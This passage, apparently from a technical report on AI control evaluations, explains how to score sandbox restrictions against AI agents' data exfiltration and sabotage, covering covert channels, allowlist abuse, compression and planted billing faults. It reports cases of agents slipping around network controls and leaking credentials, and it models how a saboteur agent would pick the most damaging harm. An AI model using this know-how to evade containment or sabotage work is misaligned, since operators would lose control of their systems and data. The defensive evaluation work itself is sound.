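A fuller measure is the total time people spend because of the restrictions. Suppose 100 tasks would normally produce 1,000 prompts, and each takes 15 seconds to answer, or 250 minutes in total. An 84% reduction leaves 160 prompts and saves 210 minutes. If someone spends three hours writing and maintaining the sandbox's rules, the saving falls to 30 minutes. If the sandbox also causes two tasks to fail, and a person needs 45 minutes to finish each, people lose an hour overall. These numbers are invented, but they show that the result can depend on work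 that a prompt count leaves out.

Inconvenient restrictions can also eventually reduce safety. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that people tend to reject or disable security measures that are too burdensome. Restrictions that do well in a test offer no protection if users turn them off to get their work done.

### Why a single test can mislead

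A one-off test can overstate the cost of restrictions because the operator has had no time to adapt. Every Boundary-Bench run starts in a fresh sandbox, so an agent that rebuilds missing tools has to do it again in the next run. A company could install the tools once for all its agents. Workarounds caused almost all the added cost on the two tasks the researchers examined closely, so installing the tools might by itself remove much of that cost. An operator could also tell the agent about the limits, or add a website to the allowlist after repeated complaints.

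Anthropic adapted its own products this way. It moved some locally installed tools out of its desktop agent's virtual machine, partly because updates to the machine kept breaking them and partly because tools that work with programs on the user's computer, such as databases, had to run directly on that computer. Changes like this recover useful work by loosening the restrictions, so evaluators have to repeat the safety test on the new version. Otherwise, they would be combining the usefulness of the new version with the safety of the original, which doesn't describe any system in use.

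A test can also underestimate how much useful work restrictions prevent, because benchmark tasks usually need less access than real work. Only 36 of the 89 Terminal-Bench reference solutions need any outside website. Of the 88 tasks with usable logs, 48 produced five or fewer refusals across all twelve agents combined at the strictest level. An office agent may need a customer database, a shared calendar and several internal services in one afternoon, and a restriction on any of them can stop the work.

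Evaluators can reduce both errors by choosing tasks from the operator's own records and letting the blue team adapt before the final test. They could give the blue team a fixed number of hours to adjust its tools and permissions on practice tasks, then measure usefulness on tasks it hasn't seen. These hours count towards the human effort the restrictions require. Comparing usefulness before and after the adjustment would show how much of the initial loss was a set-up problem. The red team would attack only the adjusted version.

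## Scoring protection against exfiltration

When the red team attacks that adjusted version by trying to steal data, the evaluators need a measurable definition of theft. It has to specify the protected data and its size, the routes by which data may legitimately leave the environment, and how much has to leave before harm is done.

How much data a thief must steal to cause harm depends on the kind of data. A thief needs nearly all of a login key, because a service will reject a key with a piece missing. A single customer record can do harm, because it exposes the customer it describes. Model weights, the numbers a language model learns in training, are more like the key. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. RAND wrote in a 2024 report on protecting weights that a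 thief who gets the whole model has direct access to the most valuable part of a developer's work.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies the valuable techniques and know-how behind better models, which may take up only a few lines of code or a few spoken sentences. It describes each insight by its size, who has access to it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the system's behaviour. Evaluators can easily miss one of the places an insight is kept. For example, a training recipe may exist both as code and as an internal document, and if the evaluators count only the code as protected, the test will not record a theft when an agent takes the document.

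### How long a theft takes

The size and the permitted rate together give the shortest time in which data can leave:

time = size / (compression factor × rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the data before sending it. Suppose the protected data is 1 TB of model weights, and the blue team limits all outgoing traffic to 1 GB a day. Without compression, the theft takes

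1,000 GB / (1 × 1 GB a day) = 1,000 days

Evaluators should score each protected asset separately, because the same traffic limit can protect a large asset and fail to protect a small one. Under a limit of 1 GB a day, exfiltrating 1 TB of model weights takes 1,000 days, or 100 days with tenfold compression. A 32-byte key takes about three milliseconds, even if the limit is spread evenly over the day at about 11,600 bytes a second. The limit deserves a high score for protecting the weights and a zero for protecting the key. The blue team would have to cut traffic to about one bit every four days to hold the key back for 1,000 days, and no agent could do useful work under that limit.

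Brown and colleagues work out the rate for a thief who has already compromised a server that runs a model for the public, and who can get data out only inside the model's normal output. With the compression factor written as *k*, their formula is

*T* = *M* / (*k* × *E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the size of the model in bits, *E* is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* is the number of user accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry stolen data. If the defender has a fixed probability *p* of detecting the theft on any given day, a theft that takes *T* days goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

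Their example uses a 3.6 TB model, at most 200,000 accounts, at most a tenth of the output and a 0.1% chance of detection per day. The table shows what those assumptions imply when *N* and *s* are at their maximum.

| What the service sends to users | Days, no compression | Chance of undetected theft | Days, 32-fold compression | Chance of undetected theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 | 0.2% | 188 | 83% |
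| Text and images | 118 | 89% | 3.7 | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 | 99.4% | 0.2 | Over 99.9% |

Adding images speeds up the theft more than 32-fold compression does, because it makes the average user's daily output 51 times larger. A blue team could therefore keep the software that produces images and voice on separate servers from the weights, as Brown and colleagues suggest, so that the server with the weights would need to send out only text.

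The formula also shows that a rate limit helps mostly by giving someone more time to notice the theft. At a 0.1% chance of detection per day, a thief who needs 1,000 days succeeds 37% of the time, and one who needs 100 days succeeds 90% of the time. These figures depend on the 0.1% rate, which Brown and colleagues call highly situational. They also list as a limitation that their model assumes the same daily chance of detection whether a thief uses a few accounts or every available one.

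The compression factor is uncertain too. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold, and after some retraining its score on a general knowledge test was 54.9%, down from 56.5%. A model with 7 billion parameters, retrained on much less data, fell from 70.5% to 61.2% after only about sevenfold compression. They reported their highest factors, 100 and more, for a larger model, but they measured how closely its restored weights matched the originals and didn't run full tests of its capabilities. Evaluators could report the exfiltration time for several factors. For the 1 TB model, it would be 1,000 days with no compression, 100 days at a factor of 10 and 10 days at a factor of 100.

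### Rate limits on model weights

At least one developer limits traffic for this reason. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the computing environments that hold its weights. Unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft in progress, and security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough that a thief would struggle to finish before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's systems. The announcement gives no rate, so outsiders can't do the calculation for Anthropic's models.

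*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic's limits as a form of strong guarantee. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is more cautious, calling the limits experimental and saying that Anthropic may eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic's security standard also excludes some attackers, including "sophisticated insiders", people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. An AI agent that maintains those systems would have the same access, so a control evaluation would have to test a case that the standard excludes.

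A cap on the total data leaving a data centre can prevent a theft that a rate limit would only delay. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB ever leaves, nobody can steal more than 10 GB over the network, whatever the method. The 10 GB is the compressed size, though, so if a thief could compress a 1 TB model 100-fold, the whole model would fit.

It is unclear whether a developer could run a public service under such a cap. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a forum post that proposes the idea, estimates that the total output of a developer's best model will be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself. The developer could reduce the amount of data uploaded by compressing the output. Copies of a weaker model, whose theft the developer could accept, would run inside and outside the protected data centre, so the strong model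 would have to send only the information needed to correct the weaker one's predictions. The post suggests that this might shrink text 100-fold, but calls that optimistic. Its author, who disclaims security expertise, guesses that there is about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee the weights against any network theft, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence.

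Compression helps both the developer and the thief. If the developer shrinks the legitimate output by a factor *a* and tightens the limit to match, while the thief compresses the weights by a factor *k*, the transfer time is multiplied by *a*/*k*. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that text generally compresses better than weights, which favours the developer. It also proposes that the most capable models answer only short, bit-limited questions from a weaker model that writes the full reply. This arrangement would also need to undergo the usefulness test, because strict limits can hurt users who need the model's output.

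Even a perfect upload limit covers only the network. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which summarises the RAND report that Irregular's chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. The upload-limits post adds that someone who has hacked the data centre could use the model there, unmonitored, without moving it. That would be less serious than losing the weights, but a score based on outgoing data would miss it.

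### The confinement problem

A blue team might prefer to allow no egress at all, but that is much harder to establish than a limit. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) explains why. It describes a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can prevent the program from reading anything else, but the program needs the private data to do its work. The confinement problem is how to keep the program from leaking that data, and an AI agent that needs customer records for its main task poses the same problem.

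Lampson identified three kinds of channel through which a program can leak data. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the program can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as its bill, whose figures can encode extra information. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. Lampson's example is the program's effect on how busy the computer is, which can in principle carry a message to anyone who can observe it.

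The surest protection is total isolation, in which the program is not allowed to call any other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak something. Without total isolation, someone has to list and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for even a moderately complex system.

"No egress" and "limited egress" are therefore different kinds of claim. If *r*ᵢ is the most data that can leave by route *i* each day, then

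total rate = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

"No egress" is true only if no data leaves by any route, including routes nobody has listed, so a single overlooked route makes it false. "At most 1 GB a day" limits only the total across all routes. Evaluators still have to look for unlisted routes, because a fast one would push the total over the limit, but a slow one would add little to it.

Suppose the blue team overlooks an unintended channel that carries one bit a second, or about 11 kB a day. This would add only about 0.001% to a limit of 1 GB a day. On its own, the channel would take about 250,000 years to carry 1 TB of weights, but just over four minutes to carry a 32-byte (256-bit) key. A blue team that claims "no egress" would therefore be almost right about how well the weights are protected, but the key would have no protection.

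Making a channel unreliable helps less than one might expect. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through reliably however small the program's effect on the system, provided it isn't zero. Information theory gives the best possible rate. If a channel carries *b* bits a second and flips each one at random with probability *e*, its capacity in bits per second is

*C* = *b* × [1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)]

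At one bit a second with 40% of the bits wrong, the channel's capacity is about 0.03 bits a second, and the key could still get out in about two and a half hours. The noise slows the theft by a factor of 34, which would help protect the weights but makes little difference for the key.

Closing unintended channels completely also reduces usefulness. In a 1975 reply to Lampson, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little effect on efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson's alternative, which reduces performance less, was to accept some leakage and limit the capacity of the covert channels. A control evaluation can record this limit as a number, alongside the rate for the intended routes.

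### What an allowlist entry permits

Most agents need some outbound network access, which is usually granted through an allowlist. A leak at Anthropic shows why it is inadequate to describe an allowlist only by its destinations.

Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, can contact Anthropic's API, which it needs to work. An outsider reported that an attacker could have a user's files sent through that API to an account the attacker controlled. The network proxy let the traffic through because its destination was on the allowlist, so the data left even though, by Anthropic's account, the sandbox worked perfectly.

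Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function that the destination offers. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. The allowed interface could answer the agent's questions, but it could also store files for any customer, and the agent had permission to use both functions. The fix was to let traffic through only if it carries the token issued to that session, so the agent can no longer use someone else's account.

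Under Lampson's rules for confinement, if a confined program calls another program, the second must either be confined too or be trusted not to leak. Every service on an allowlist is a program that the agent calls, and the blue team usually can't confine it, so the service must be trusted not to leak. Being honest and well run isn't enough, because a service that lets customers share files will pass on stolen data in normal operation.

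Other allowlists have failed in the same way. Houlamy and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's internal security tests used a permitted package server to get around network controls and pass notes between runs.

In the notation for restriction sets, a blue team that records only the destination of each allowlist entry leaves reachable states out of *R*(*p*). For each entry, it should also list the operations that accept data from the agent and the people who can read that data afterwards. If a package repository only serves downloads, the agent can send out little data except in the requests themselves, whereas it can send out a great deal through a site where anyone can publish. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of protection against exfiltration. Boundary-Bench's allowlist blocks most of the internet but includes GitHub, where users publish code and text, so its effect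 on usefulness doesn't show that it would stop a theft.

Stand-in servers in a test should offer the same operations as the real services. If evaluators replace a file-sharing service with a copy that only serves downloads, the red team can't exploit the upload function and the allowlist will look safe. The red team should also have its own account on the copy if an outsider could open one on the real service.

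Network limits are still worth having, since they can stop thefts that a monitor has little chance of noticing. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The agent sent cloud login details to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. An egress rule that blocked the address would have stopped all 24 thefts if it had held, as would a file limit that kept the login details out of the agent's reach.

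### Three scores for the same run

Evaluators can score an exfiltration attempt by whether the theft succeeded, by how much data was lost, or by how long it would take to lose a harmful amount. These measures can lead to different conclusions. The table shows two eight-hour runs under the limit of 1 GB a day. In one, the agent sends out the key, and in the other it uses the whole allowance to send uncompressed weights.

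| Score | Key | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Theft succeeded | Yes | No |
| Amount lost | 32 bytes | 333 MB |
| Time until a harmful amount is lost | 3 milliseconds | 1,000 days |

Success or failure is the right score for the key, because a thief either has a working key or doesn't. Evaluators can check this by asking the red team to log in with what it received, which works however the agent disguised the key. They could also plant a distinctive marker in the data and search outgoing traffic for it, but this would miss a key the agent had re-encoded.

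The same score is misleading for the weights. In eight hours the agent can send at most 0.03% of the model, so the theft will fail in every run of that length, even if the agent has complete control of the route. Two hundred such failures are no evidence that the weights would stay secure through three years of steady leaking. The same test would also miss an unintended channel that carried ten bytes a day, because leaking even the key would take more than three days.

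Scoring by the amount of data lost captures slow leaks, and it suits customer records, where each additional record lost adds harm. But the number of bytes lost doesn't measure harm. Losing 333 MB of the weights would score ten million times worse than losing the key, even though the thief can't yet use the weights and can already use the key. Dividing the amount lost by the amount needed to cause harm fixes this, with scores of 0.03% for the weights and 100% for the key. Evaluators also need to count all the data the thief can reconstruct, because compressed traffic contains more protected data than its size suggests.

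The best score for a rate limit is the time until a harmful amount of data is lost, but evaluators usually have to calculate it. They can measure the fastest rate the red team achieves in a short test, then divide the harmful amount by the product of that rate and an assumed compression factor. This assumes that the rate stays constant and that nobody intervenes. Evaluators can't measure the compression factor with a dummy file of random data, even one of the right size, because random data can't be compressed as real weights can.

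The average time to exfiltration can also mislead, because a run in which the agent finds no way out has no time to record. Suppose one restriction set stops 190 of 200 attempts and lets ten through within an hour, while another lets all 200 through after a week. Averaging only the successful thefts makes the first set look worse. A better summary is the share of runs in which a harmful amount has left by a given time. After a day, that share is 5% for the first set and zero for the second, and after a week it is 5% and 100%.

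All three scores describe single runs, but a deployment may have thousands. If each run can leak 30 kB and the operator starts 10,000 runs a day, 300 MB can leave every day. A thief who collects the pieces could have the 1 TB model in about nine years, or in 11 months with tenfold compression. A limit on each run therefore doesn't replace a limit on the total, and the evaluators should calculate how long exfiltration would take across the whole deployment.

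Data can also leave after the run ends. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, since it could otherwise store what it learned and release it later. Many agents keep notes or a working folder between sessions, so evaluators who stop measuring when the run ends should check whether protected data remains where a later run or an outsider could read it.

It also matters how long the data stays valuable, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its shelf life. They note that some techniques give an advantage for only weeks. A theft that takes 1,000 days may deliver a model that newer ones have long overtaken. Operators can't easily shorten the shelf life of weights, but they can replace a key as often as they like. An unintended channel that carries one bit an hour needs almost 11 days to leak a 256-bit key, so if the operator issues a new key every day, the thief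 never gets more than 24 bits of any key. At one bit a second, the faster channel from the earlier example would leak the whole key in just over four minutes, well before a daily replacement.

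## Scoring protection against sabotage

An agent can commit sabotage without moving any data out of its environment, so even a perfect egress limit may offer no protection. Often the agent needs only the permissions its work requires, as with the undercharging fault in the billing task. Containment can limit how far the damage spreads, but it can't check the quality of the agent's work. A file permission, for example, determines whether the agent can write to invoice.py, not whether what it writes is correct.

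Tightly contained agents deliver faulty work even when they aren't attempting sabotage. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents had no network access, and the grader accepted only the files that each task allowed them to edit. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks passed functional tests, but the best agent's code both worked and withstood a known attack on only 25.1% of tasks. The instructions didn't mention security. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2%, with no change to its access. A saboteur would ignore such a request, but its faults would also leave the environment in the files that the agent is supposed to deliver.

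*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, classifies scans of agent-written code separately from methods that confine an agent. It describes another benchmark on which the best pairing of agent and model produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time.

### Where the damage occurs

Evaluators should score damage inside the environment, damage to connected systems and faults in delivered work separately, because different restrictions affect each.

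| Damage | Billing example | Restrictions that help | When the loss occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the environment | The agent deletes its working copy of the program | Read-only or no-delete folders, snapshots | During the run |
| To connected systems | The agent wipes the live customer database | Withheld credentials, read-only accounts, network limits | During the run or soon after |
| Through delivered work | The agent's code undercharges customers | Fewer editable files, read-only tests, gradual release | Days or months later |

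Much of the damage agents do happens inside the sandbox, which only protects what is outside it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Of those 207, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, so confining every agent to its project would have left more than half of the cases possible. The researchers conclude that a sandbox "only limits the blast radius". Public reports probably over-represent dramatic accidents, but Anthropic makes the same point about its desktop agent, which could still damage anything in the folder the user selects.

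For connected systems, the most important limit is usually whether the agent can write. According to Anthropic, operators can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to a live system. Withholding write access does little harm to the main task if it only requires reading, such as counting late payers. An agent that has to correct customers' addresses needs write access, which also lets it enter wrong addresses.

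Evaluators can measure damage to files and connected systems by comparing their state before and after the run. But this misses damage that the agent reversed before the run ended, such as locking customers out for an hour. Tu and Tu avoid a similar problem by checking each action before and after it runs and keeping the highest level of risk the agent reached. They also record blocked attempts, which do no damage but show what the agent tried to do.

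Restrictions can reduce the harm from faulty work, but they don't correct the fault. With gradual release, for example, new code handles a small share of customers at first, so a fault that undercharges them loses less money.

### Harm that starts after the run

Suppose the red team's fault undercharges customers by $2,000 a day once the company releases the code. The run ends before any new invoice goes out, so a score taken at that moment records no loss. The eventual loss is

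loss = daily loss × days until someone stops it

If someone finds the fault after 20 days, the company has lost $40,000, and after 60 days it has lost $120,000.

Evaluations usually check at the end of a run whether the code passes its tests, but a careful saboteur will make sure it does. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) check whether code parses, whether it passes functional tests, whether a scanner finds security problems, and whether an attacker could plausibly exploit it. People then review the code that passes the first two checks but fails either of the others. In one case, an agent assigned to repair a program that ran unsafe commands added a length check but kept the unsafe call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. The study found 170 such failures in 1,030 runs, but all the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small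 model, so the method is more useful than the failure rate.

Scanners look for known kinds of weakness, and a wrong discount in a billing rule isn't one of them. But the red team in a control evaluation knows what it planted, so the evaluators can require it to submit a test that exposes the fault, such as an invoice for an affected customer. They then count the sabotage as successful if the code both passes the main task's tests and undercharges the customer in the red team's test. The code has to pass the main task's tests because a company is unlikely to release a program that doesn't work.

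Wu and colleagues accept a security test only if it fails on the vulnerable version of a program and passes on the repaired one, and the same rule would suit the red team's tests. Evaluators should also run those tests on code from honest runs, because honest agents sometimes introduce the same fault. If the fault appears in 30% of attacked runs and 5% of honest ones, the attack accounts for about 25 of the 30 percentage points.

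These tests show that a fault exists, but not how long it would last. Evaluators can't wait months for each result, so they have to estimate a fault's lifetime from software already in use. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) scanned public projects before and after about 302,600 changes made with AI coding assistants, then tracked the new problems. Of those that could be tracked, 22.7% remained in the latest version. In one project, an assistant used a constant that it had never defined, and a maintainer fixed the resulting error more than three weeks later.

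The 22.7% is a poor estimate of how long sabotage would last. Most of the problems the scanners found (89.3%) were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. The 22.7% also combines old changes with recent ones that nobody has had much time to fix. A problem can also disappear because someone rewrote the file for another reason.

Another method is to trace bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) does this and finds that agents' contributions were slightly less likely than people's to contain such changes. Comparing agents with people is useful for judging honest agents, since human work has faults too. But the method counts only bugs that someone found and fixed, so it would miss the best-hidden sabotage.

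### Three scores for the same restriction

A score for sabotage also has to reflect how much each harm would cost. In the billing example, suppose that wiping the live database would cost $100,000, the undercharging $40,000 if someone found it after 20 days, and deleting the working copy $5,000. The blue team removes the largest loss by withdrawing permission to write to the live database.

Let *H*(*p*) be the set of harms still possible under restriction set *p*, *H*(0) the set possible in the open environment, and *L*ᵢ the loss from harm *i*. Three scores are possible:

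share of harms blocked = 1 − |*H*(*p*)| / |*H*(0)| = 1 − 2/3 = 33%

share of summed loss blocked = 1 − Σ *L*ᵢ over *H*(*p*) / Σ *L*ᵢ over *H*(0) = 1 − 45/145 = 69%

cut in the worst loss = 1 − max *L*ᵢ over *H*(*p*) / max *L*ᵢ over *H*(0) = 1 − 40/100 = 60%

The cut in the worst loss is a suitable measure when the agent switches to the most damaging harm still available. The restriction stops this agent from wiping the database, which would cause a loss of 100, so it plants the billing fault instead and causes a loss of 40. Also preventing it from deleting the working copy would raise the share of harms blocked to 67% and the share of summed loss blocked to 72%, but the cut in the worst loss would stay at 60% because the agent would plant the billing fault either way.

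The switching agent has therefore moved to the harm it can do with the permissions its work requires. A blue team can keep raising the other two scores by removing minor harms, but the worst remaining loss won't fall until someone reduces the damage that faulty work can do.

The summed loss is the right measure if the agent picks one of the three harms at random and gives up if it fails, or if it can carry out every available harm in the same run. In the first case, the restrictions cut the average loss from about 48 to 15, or by 69%. The share of harms blocked is useful mainly for checking how many of the listed harms the restrictions cover.

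Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found in *Nature plays with dice* that the best policy against chance events is to spend where each dollar prevents the most damage, while the best policy against a strategic attacker is to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. An honest agent's accidents are closer to chance events, so a blue team worried about accidents as well as sabotage should look at the scores for both.

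Either score can be higher. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (Bier and Gutfraind, 2019) studies attackers who observe the defences and then strike the most valuable undefended target. One of its data sets covers expected property losses from terrorism in ten US urban areas, led by New York at $413 million and Chicago at $115 million. Another is an invented set of ten targets with similar values, the top two being 719 and 712. The table compares the effect of protecting the most valuable target in each set with the billing example.

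| Targets | Share of targets protected | Share of summed loss blocked | Cut in the worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing harms | 33% | 69% | 60% |
| Ten urban areas | 10% | 57% | 72% |
| Ten similar targets | 10% | 11% | 1% |

When targets are nearly equal in importance, protecting one only makes the attacker move to another. Similarly, if a blue team locked one of ten equally important databases, the attacker would target one of the other nine.

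### Agents with other aims or better information

An agent may rank the harms differently from the operator. If it wants to help the undercharged customers, it would plant the billing fault even with access to the database, so withdrawing that access doesn't reduce the damage it does. In a similar example from Bier and Gutfraind, the defender protects the busiest airport, but the attacker chooses by city size and was already going to strike a different one. The worst remaining loss is still an upper limit on any single harm in the list, whatever the agent prefers. But the 60% reduction applies only to an agent that shares the operator's ranking.

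The agent's best choice of harm also depends on whether it can tell in advance which attempts will succeed. If it can't, it should choose the harm with the highest *q*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is the probability that an attempt at harm *i* succeeds. Suppose the billing fault gets through half the time and deleting the working copy always works. The expected losses are then 20 and 5, so the agent should plant the fault. If it can tell whether the fault will get through, it can plant the fault when it will and delete the working copy when it won't, which raises the average loss to 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5.

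Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that the best defence can depend on what the attacker is able to learn beforehand. In their example, one attack has a 60% chance of success and the other 30%. A defender who considers only those figures would put all their resources into stopping the first attack. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether that attack will work, the defender does better to protect partly against both, which saves an expected 576,000 lives instead of 540,000. A red team should therefore let its agent explore the environment before it commits to a side task. If the evaluators assign one side task to each run and average the results, they will underestimate the threat from an agent that can choose its side task.

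### Damage that someone can undo

An operator can lose ten minutes or a year's work to the same sabotage, depending on whether anyone can reverse it. Of the cases with a known outcome in the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% could not be fully repaired.

Read-only access is the strongest protection for a file, but it rules out any task that has to change the file. A no-delete rule permits more work but gives less protection, because an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to erase its contents by overwriting it. Overwriting was also more common than deletion in the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues studied (44% versus 39%).

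Snapshots and staged changes let the agent write freely while the operator keeps the ability to undo what it does. A snapshot is a copy of the files at one moment, which the operator can restore in a rollback. Staging holds the agent's changes apart from the real files until a person accepts them. The agent must not be able to tamper with either safeguard. Git, for example, normally keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder inside the project, where an agent with write access can delete it.

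Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that stages every change and takes a snapshot after each command. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command secretly damaged the project. Without YoloFS, the agent caused the damage in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it treated the changes as normal, but they stayed staged, so the user could still reject them. A control evaluation should give no credit for the eight reversals, because a saboteur wouldn't undo its own work. Staging still offers some protection, since the agent can't approve its own changes, but only if the user recognises the damage.

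This protection seems to reduce usefulness very little. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced the number of user decisions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Each task was a single operation, such as copying a file, so reviewing the changes from a long session could take much more of a user's time.

Snapshots don't improve a score that counts only whether sabotage occurred, because the agent still does the damage. Suppose the red team tries to wipe a project folder in 200 runs under each of two backup arrangements.

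| | Nightly backup | Hourly snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that wiped the folder | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Time to restore the files | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Most work lost permanently | 24 hours | 1 hour |

These figures are invented, but evaluators can measure real ones by restoring the files after each successful sabotage attempt. They should report recovery time and permanent loss separately. A hospital may be unable to go six hours without its records, while a research group might accept that wait but not the loss of a day's measurements.

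Rollback works only if someone notices the damage in time. In the reports Zhong and colleagues studied that recorded when users noticed, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. If an operator keeps snapshots for 30 days and nobody finds the billing fault for 60 days, no snapshot from before the fault remains. Even if one did, restoring the whole project from it would also discard two months of honest work. Reverting the code wouldn't recover the money from undercharged customers, and restoring a local folder wouldn't repair a remote database.

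An agent that wants to do lasting damage will prefer irreversible harms. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which spending on detection reduces reversible harm but pushes attackers towards irreversible harm. In the model, any such spending increases the total risk when the attacker is sufficiently capable. This result depends on the assumption that attackers switch in this way, and the model doesn't establish that real ones do. Evaluators can allow for the possibility by calculating the worst remaining loss a second time, counting only permanent losses.

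### Whether the weights are arbitrary

Someone has to decide that wiping the database is two and a half times as bad as the billing fault. A critic could call these weights arbitrary, and a blue team could choose weights that favour its own restrictions. But leaving the weights out doesn't avoid the problem, because a plain count of harms treats a wiped database as no worse than a deleted working copy.

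Evaluators can publish the weights before the blue team chooses its restrictions, so that no one can adjust the weights to get a particular result. Publishing could help an attacker, since Brown and Cox describe one who reads the defender's ranking of likely attacks and deliberately picks something else. The worst remaining loss already accounts for this, because it is calculated as if the agent knows which harm is worst and chooses it.

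The evaluators should then vary the weights and report whether the ranking of the options changes. Some rankings can't change, because a restriction set that blocks everything another blocks, and more, does at least as well under any weights. Scores can also change a lot while the ranking stays the same, as happened when Sharma and colleagues varied their permission weights.

Other rankings depend on a number that the evaluators can investigate. Suppose the blue team can either remove the agent's write access to the database or release new billing code to only a tenth of customers for the first 60 days. Gradual release cuts the loss from undercharging by 90%, but the agent can still wipe the database. The table shows the worst remaining loss in thousands of dollars.

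| Days until someone finds the billing fault | Loss from the fault, no restrictions | Worst loss, no database writing | Worst loss, gradual release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 120 | 120 | 100 |

Withdrawing database access is better if someone finds the fault within 50 days, and gradual release is better if the search takes longer. The dispute over weights now depends on how long this company takes to find billing faults, which its repair records may help to estimate. If the records suggest 10 to 30 days, the evaluators don't need a more precise estimate, because withdrawing access is better across that whole range. As Brown and Cox point out, information that can't change a decision has no value, even if it makes the predictions more accurate.

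If the plausible range runs from 20 to 60 days, the records aren't enough to rank the options. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst result across the plausible range is least bad. They apply this rule to uncertain attack probabilities, but it also works for uncertain losses. Here it favours gradual release, whose worst loss is 100 instead of 120. This choice is cautious, because withdrawing database access does better over most of the range. If the main tasks can tolerate both restrictions, the blue team can combine them, which reduces the worst loss to 5 after 20 days and 12 after 60.

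## Allowing for containment that fails, and comparing it with a monitor

In the billing example, withdrawing write access to the database and releasing new code in stages reduce the worst loss to $5,000 or $12,000, but only if both restrictions hold. If an administrator forgot to change the agent's database account, the agent can still wipe the database, and the worst loss is $100,000 again. The containment failure rate, written *e*, is the probability that a limit the blue team believes is in force doesn't hold.

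Evaluators can set *e* to zero without meaning to. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access control system for agents, treats the agent as untrusted but assumes that the system and the permissions people enter in it can be trusted. If someone omits or misconfigures a restriction, the system can't prevent the resulting misuse. Trusting the permissions is sensible for a designer, since no program can determine which ones its owner meant to give, but in a control evaluation it makes restrictions look safer than they are.

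Comparing a restriction with a monitor on test results alone favors the restriction. When a monitor misses an attack, it usually does so during the test, and the miss lowers its score. Restrictions rarely fail during a test, partly because careful evaluators check each sandbox first and discard it if a limit hasn't loaded, so a restriction's score leaves out most of its failures.

### The break-even failure rate

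To put the failures back, evaluators can average over the two cases:

harm = (1 − *e*) × harm inside + *e* × harm outside

"Harm inside" is the share of attacked runs in which the side task succeeds while the limits hold, and "harm outside" is the share when they fail. As an invented example, suppose these are 2% and 40%. Suppose also that if the blue team instead leaves the environment open and relies on a monitor, the side task succeeds in 3% of attacked runs.

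| Containment failure rate | Harm with restrictions | Harm with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
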